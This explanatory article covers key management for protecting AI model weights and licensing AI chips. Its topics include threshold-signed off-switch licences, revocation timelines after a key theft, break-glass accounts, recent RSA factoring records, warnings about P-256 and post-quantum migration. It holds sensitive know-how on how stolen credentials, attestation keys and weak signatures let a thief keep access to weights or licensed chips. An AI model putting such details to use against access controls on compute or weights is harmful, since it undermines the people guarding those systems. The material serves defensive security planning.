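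Petrie would not let chipmakers decide on licences, because they might approve customers to avoid bad publicity. He leaves open which regulators should decide, and suggests that several sign together. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, to guard against abuse. Threshold signatures make this possible by letting any *k* of *n* parties issue a licence. Any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can then stop the chips by refusing to sign. In a two-of-three system, it takes two parties to issue a licence and two to withhold it. If all three have to sign, a thief needs all three keys to issue a licence, but any one party can shut down every chip.

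The case for a remote off switch is strongest for exports to places where the seller's courts have no power. A government can inspect a domestic AI company or take it to court even if it cannot shut down the company's computers remotely, and a licensing failure could interrupt a training run that had broken no rules. Location reports are a more modest step, because a mistaken report leads to an inspection rather than a shutdown. Baker and colleagues add that many technologies for checking how AI chips are used still have to be built or tested against determined attackers.

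## How the two designs differ when keys must be replaced, revoked or recovered

Companies, chipmakers and regulators sometimes have to replace a key because somebody has stolen it, lost it or found a weakness in the mathematics behind it. An administrator can usually replace a key for networked operator access by changing a list on a server, but a key for hardware-rooted access may have to last as long as the chip.

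| | Networked operator access | Hardware-rooted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the key | The user's device or program generates it, and the company registers it | The chipmaker installs a secret at the factory, and the chip derives other keys from it |
| Where the secret is | In a security key, a file or a program's memory | In the chip's fuses, or for licences in the authoriser's vault |
| Who can change it | The company's administrators | The maker, for keys that depend on firmware; nobody, for the factory secret |
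| How fast a stolen key stops working | Minutes to hours | Minutes if the company keeps its own list of chips, but days or weeks elsewhere |
| What happens offline | New logins fail, but open sessions and some unexpired credentials still work | The chip can still check firmware and licences, but stops when its licence runs out |

### A key found stolen at noon

Suppose malware has been on the engineer's laptop since the morning. It copied her SSH private key, the eight-hour certificate she received at 9:00, and a one-hour storage token issued at 11:55. The thief also opened an SSH session on a node. She reports the theft at noon, and an administrator disables her account at 12:05.

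The same day, a technician finds an interposer on node 212, so the company has to assume somebody has extracted the processor's attestation key. At 12:05 an administrator removes that processor from the key management service's list of known chips.

| What the thief has | When it stops working |
|---|---|
| The engineer's account at the login service | 12:05 |
| The storage token | 12:55, unless the storage service checks each token with the login service |
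| The SSH certificate | 17:00, or when every node has a list of revoked keys that includes hers |
| The open SSH session | When somebody closes it |
| The processor's attestation key, at the company's own key service | 12:05 |
| The same key, at a verifier that accepts any genuine chip | When the maker has revoked its certificate and the verifier has fetched the new list |
| Weights already copied and decrypted | Never |

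Even after the account is disabled, the thief can therefore start new SSH sessions until 17:00, and a session opened before then can continue afterwards. To end access sooner, administrators also have to send the revoked key to every node, close her sessions and block her tokens. If the thief might have the checkpoint's decryption key, the company should re-encrypt its stored copies under a new key.

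The company can block the stolen attestation key as quickly as the engineer's account, but only because a server keeps the list of chips. A verifier that instead relies on revocation lists, downloaded every 30 days, could accept the key for up to 33 days if the maker takes three days to confirm the theft. The theft of a regulator's licence key would be worse, because chips with the matching public key wired into them would accept licences signed with the stolen key for as long as they work.

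### Expiry, revocation lists and status checks

A revocation list contains the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates and is signed by the authority that issued them. Servers download the list and can then check certificates without contacting any other system. If the authority publishes a list every 24 hours and servers fetch it every hour, a stolen key can work for up to 25 hours after the authority revokes its certificate.

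With an online status check, the server queries the authority about one certificate and gets a signed answer such as "good" or "revoked". An attacker could replay a "good" answer from before the theft, so the server can include a nonce in its query. Large public services have often omitted the nonce so they can sign one answer and send it to everybody. An old answer then works until it expires.

Short-lived certificates need neither method if the company can tolerate a stolen key working for the hour or so until its certificate expires. The web is moving this way. Let's Encrypt, a large public certificate authority, closed its online status service in 2025, and industry rules will cut the maximum lifetime of public website certificates to 47 days in 2029.

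Short lifetimes also help when an algorithm becomes doubtful. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use keys on P-256, a common elliptic curve, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Hurst (2026) calculated in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority, but that nearly all of these will expire before the deadline. Most website owners will therefore get a safe replacement at an ordinary renewal. Chrome's rule doesn't cover private authorities, such as one that issues certificates to programs on a training cluster, so an AI company has to replace those itself.

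### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it admits people when its checks break, and fails closed if it refuses them. METR lost its API key after a researcher's application failed open, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026).

Browsers have often accepted a certificate when the online service for checking its revocation status didn't respond. An attacker who can redirect a victim's traffic to a server with a stolen certificate can usually also block the status check. In 2012 Adam Langley, then at Google, compared such checks to a seat belt that snaps when the car crashes.

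If an OpenSSH server can't read its list of revoked keys, it refuses public-key logins from everyone. This is safer against theft than accepting logins without checking the list, but a company that sends a damaged list to 10,000 nodes could lock out all its engineers at once.

Off-switch chips also fail closed, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days to give owners time to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, owners could exchange nonces and licences over a satellite link or carry them on storage devices.

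A company can choose a different failure policy for each action. Requests to decrypt weights should fail closed, because a theft is permanent and a delay only wastes some working time. A running training job could reasonably continue through a short failure of the certificate authority, because otherwise an attacker could halt the run by taking the authority offline.

### Facebook's lockout and emergency accounts

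On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, Facebook's vice president of infrastructure, described the cause the next day in a post, *More details about the October 4 outage*. During routine maintenance, engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the network between Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected the data centres instead, and a bug kept an auditing tool from blocking it.

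Facebook's name servers, which tell computers where to find its sites, withdrew from the internet because they could no longer reach the data centres. Engineers lost remote access when the network failed, and many of their internal tools needed the same name servers. Facebook sent staff to the data centres, but the buildings were hard to enter and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. Janardhan thought better security the rest of the time was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure.

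His argument applies to model weights too, but much of the delay came from a circular dependency, in which engineers needed the network to repair the network. An AI company can make the same mistake by running its login service on the cluster it protects, or by encrypting the login server's disk with a key that only a logged-in employee can fetch.

Companies keep emergency accounts, often called break-glass accounts, for when the usual login service is down. Microsoft advises customers of its login service to keep at least two. These accounts attract thieves because they have broad powers and bypass some of the usual rules. Nobody uses them day to day, so a stolen password may go unnoticed for months.

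Hardware security keys, kept in a safe that takes two people to open, protect emergency accounts better than passwords do. Every use should set off an alarm, and staff have to test the accounts regularly, or they may find out during an outage that a key has expired. The accounts don't need access to weights, because an engineer can restart a login service without being able to decrypt a checkpoint.

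Emergency access to a licensed chip would be harder to limit. A master licence that worked without a fresh nonce would let anyone who copied it run every chip that accepted it. Petrie proposes no such licence, but without one, losing every copy of the authoriser's private key would permanently disable the chips, because no administrator can register a new public key with them.

### Why a key in silicon stays there

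The first code a chip runs has to check the next piece of firmware with a public key it already has. If software could replace that key, an intruder could install their own and sign malicious firmware with the matching private key. Manufacturers therefore put the public key, or a 32-byte hash of it, into read-only memory or fuses. This also prevents the owner from removing the key if a thief obtains the private half.

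Designers can reduce the damage by using the fixed key as little as possible. Its private half stays offline in a vault and signs only the public keys for everyday firmware releases. If a thief steals an everyday key, the maker signs a new one and ships firmware that burns a fuse to block the old one.

Some chips come with spare keys. NXP's i.MX processors, which are common in cars and industrial equipment, can store a hash that covers four public keys, and the manufacturer of the finished product can revoke three of them by burning fuses. The fourth must remain valid, because a chip with no valid key could never start again.

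Petrie would also give different batches of chips different licence keys. If a million chips came in 20 batches, a thief with one stolen key could unlock 50,000 of them, five times the number Petrie's design is meant to prevent. Keeping the loss to 10,000 chips would take about 100 batches, and the authoriser would have 100 keys to guard.

Attestation keys that are tied to the firmware version are easier to replace. Intel calls the process a trusted computing base recovery:

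1. The maker releases corrected firmware with a higher security version number.
2. The machine's owner installs it and restarts the machine.
3. The chip derives a new attestation key, and the owner obtains a certificate for it.
4. The maker lists the older version as out of date.
5. Verifiers stop accepting reports from the older version.

The old key's signatures are still valid, so a thief can use it until step 5. A company that updates 500 nodes a day needs 20 days to update 10,000. If its key service requires the new version from every node on the first day, most of the cluster can't get decryption keys, but if it waits until the last day, the thief has 20 days to use the old key. The service can instead require the new version from each node as soon as that node has restarted. If the thief has the factory secret, the company has to replace the chip.

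### RSA records and 1024-bit keys

Keys also become unsafe when attackers learn to compute them. An RSA private key depends on two large prime numbers, and the public key contains their product. Anyone who can factor that product into the two primes can work out the private key.

The record for factoring a public RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored one of 862 bits, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored one of 896 bits with help from Claude, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. AI agents helped Lu adapt a known algorithm, the number field sieve, to graphics processors (GPUs). His work took about 4,900 GPU-days and would have cost about $414,000 at market prices, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU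 a AI agenti* (2026). Weis used up to 2,048 GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026).

These results give a rough idea of the cost of breaking a 1024-bit key. Cook's *New RSA number factored* puts an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 keys of an ordinary cipher. The usual figure for 1024-bit RSA is 80 bits, so breaking a 1024-bit key should take about 2^6 = 64 times as much work as factoring Lu's number. At Lu's prices that is about $26 million, or five months on 2,048 graphics chips, although the larger calculation also needs more memory. RAND's OC4 attackers have $10 million per operation, so the cost is somewhat beyond them but trivial for OC5. Weis said that 1024-bit keys were now vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre chips.

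NIST stopped approving new 1024-bit RSA signatures after 2013, but old devices may still depend on such keys, especially where the maker fixed them in hardware. Giving each device its own key also helps less than it used to. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), Google DeepMind's agents found a way to attack many keys of the same length together, so factoring each additional 1024-bit key takes about one-thirtieth of the computation that earlier methods needed.

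An attacker may be able to forge RSA signatures without the private key. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego and Inria in France could forge them offline after temporary access to a device that applies the key to any number it receives, without the usual padding. For a 1024-bit key, the attack took about 1,380 core-years, compared with 500,000 to 1,000,000 for factoring, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). At 2048 bits it would take about 2^90 operations, which is still infeasible, and the attack isn't practical against the common padded signatures.

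Some hardware security modules, the devices companies use to guard important keys, offer such an interface. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the researchers tested the attack on Thales Luna modules. An intruder who had used a module with a 1024-bit key for long enough could keep forging signatures after losing access to it, so the company would have to replace the key as well as remove the intruder.

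### The warning about P-256

Most newer systems use elliptic curves instead of RSA. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found flaws in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

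The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and for the family of signatures that includes Ed25519, but did not list RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, were probably broken or much weaker than expected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3072 bits.

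Google's announcement the next day supports Valsorda's reading. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) points out that Chrome will reject authorities with P-256 keys but still accept those with RSA-2048 keys, although experts had considered P-256 the stronger of the two. Nobody has publicly shown an attack. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, said there was no indication that the browser makers believed a practical break exists today.

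In October, researchers in Bochum described an algorithm for ordinary computers that finds the private number *d* from the public point *d*G in fewer steps than the best general methods, which had needed an exponential number. They did not say how much computation it would take to break P-256, according to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*.

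If the 256-bit curves are weak, the networked systems are easier to repair than Petrie's licence blocks. An engineer with an Ed25519 SSH key can generate a new key in seconds, and an administrator can remove the old one from the nodes. Most security keys sign with P-256, so those that support nothing stronger would need replacing. Intel's attestation reports use P-256, while AMD's and NVIDIA's use P-384. Petrie's licence blocks use ECDSA in fixed circuits, so a weakness in the chosen curve would affect every block for the life of the chip. He therefore recommends putting several algorithms on each chip, including some that quantum computers can't break.

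Servers often keep their identity keys in a TPM, a security chip on the main board. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256, and that RSA signatures are much slower, which matters if the chip has to sign for every connection. He considers leaving the P-256 keys in the TPM. Extracting a key from a TPM costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so if breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the TPM may still be safer than a stronger key on disk.

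Garrett admits that nobody outside the companies and governments involved knows the cost. His comparison also leaves out that a thief has to get hold of a TPM to extract its key, while someone who can break P-256 needs only the public key and can work from anywhere. Slower RSA signatures are probably the better temporary choice for servers with access to weights.

### What a quantum computer would do

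A large quantum computer would break elliptic curves of every practical size. Write Q for the public key, which is the point *d*G. The attack, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994, uses the function

f(*a*, *b*) = *a*G + *b*Q

Because Q = *d*G, increasing *a* by *d* and reducing *b* by 1 adds *d*G and takes away the same point:

f(*a* + *d*, *b* − 1) = f(*a*, *b*)

If *d* is 25, for example, the function repeats whenever *a* rises by 25 and *b* falls by 1. A quantum computer can process a huge number of pairs together and use interference to find this pattern, which reveals *d*. A similar method factors RSA numbers.

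No existing quantum computer can break P-256. Researchers at Caltech and the company Oratomic estimate that a machine with about 26,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could do so in a few days, according to *The qubit count just collapsed*. Earlier estimates were in the millions of qubits.

If a quantum computer could break these keys, an attacker could use a verifier's list of public keys, which is harmless to publish today, to work out every matching private key. Old login signatures still couldn't be replayed, so a company that replaced its keys in time would be safe from that attack. But an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. A recorded key release could eventually reveal the key to a checkpoint, so the connections that carry key releases need quantum-resistant key exchange first.

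### Migration dates

The American government and several companies have set dates for moving to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA's requirements for national security systems have a deadline of 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* attributes the dates for federal agencies to a June memo from the White House budget office, while Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, attribute them to an executive order from the same month.

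| Who | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems | New equipment has to meet the NSA's post-quantum requirements | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its transition, with authentication services first | 2029 |
| Federal agencies, most important systems | Key exchange | End of 2030 |
| Federal agencies, most important systems | Signatures | End of 2031 |
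| Federal agencies, other systems | Everything | 2035 |

The federal dates don't bind AI companies that don't run government systems. They also suit servers better than chips. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust can be difficult to update during a device's life, and that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection could require expensive replacement. An accelerator bought in 2027 may still be working in 2032.

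### Larger signatures

NIST's main replacement for ECDSA and Ed25519 is ML-DSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its keys and signatures are much larger than those of ECDSA and Ed25519.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
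| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes |

The extra size of ML-DSA keys and signatures hardly matters for most access to weights. With ML-DSA-87, the keys and signatures in an H100's report and its five certificates would grow from about 1 kilobyte to about 41 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a checkpoint. Size matters more for chip licences. Renewing 10,000 chips with 10,000 security blocks each would take 242 gigabytes of ML-DSA-44 signatures, compared with 6.4 gigabytes for ECDSA, and the owner would have to load them twice a day. Each block would also need a larger circuit to check the signatures.

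Lattice schemes have drawn attacks too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, its counterpart for key exchange. The algorithm's advantage grows with one dimension of the lattice, but both standards keep that dimension at 256 and reach higher security in another way. Against the smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). This panel of independent cryptographers advises organisations to continue the move, choose the highest security level they can, and build systems that let them replace any one scheme quickly. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics.

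### Support in SSH, security keys and chips

SSH is furthest along in the move to quantum-resistant cryptography. OpenSSH has used quantum-resistant key exchange by default since 2022, and version 10.6 supports login keys that combine ML-DSA-44 with Ed25519, so an attacker has to break both to forge a login. Valsorda recommends switching to these keys now. He also warns that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable key remains trusted, so leaving an old Ed25519 key on a node's list of trusted keys would undo the benefit.

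In FIDO2, a website sends the security key a list of the algorithms it accepts, so a company can introduce ML-DSA alongside ECDSA. Google showed in 2023 that a small security key could produce a hybrid signature with about 20 kilobytes of memory. But staff with YubiKeys would need new devices, and the company would have to register these while it could still trust the old ones.

Cremers and colleagues mention two early research proposals for a post-quantum version of SPDM, the protocol that chips use to identify themselves. The DMTF then added ML-DSA and ML-KEM to version 1.4 of the standard in 2025. A chip can use these algorithms only if its firmware supports them and its maker has certified a suitable key. The H100's identity key is for elliptic-curve signatures, and a firmware update can't change the fuses that hold it.

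New firmware could generate an ML-DSA key and have the old identity key sign it. But anyone who later broke the old key could sign a false replacement, so a verifier couldn't rely on that signature alone. A company that owns its accelerators could avoid this by collecting the new public keys while the old signatures are still trustworthy and storing them on its own list of chips. The startup code would still check firmware with the old algorithm, unless the maker had built in another. An attacker who broke that algorithm and controlled the host could sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept.
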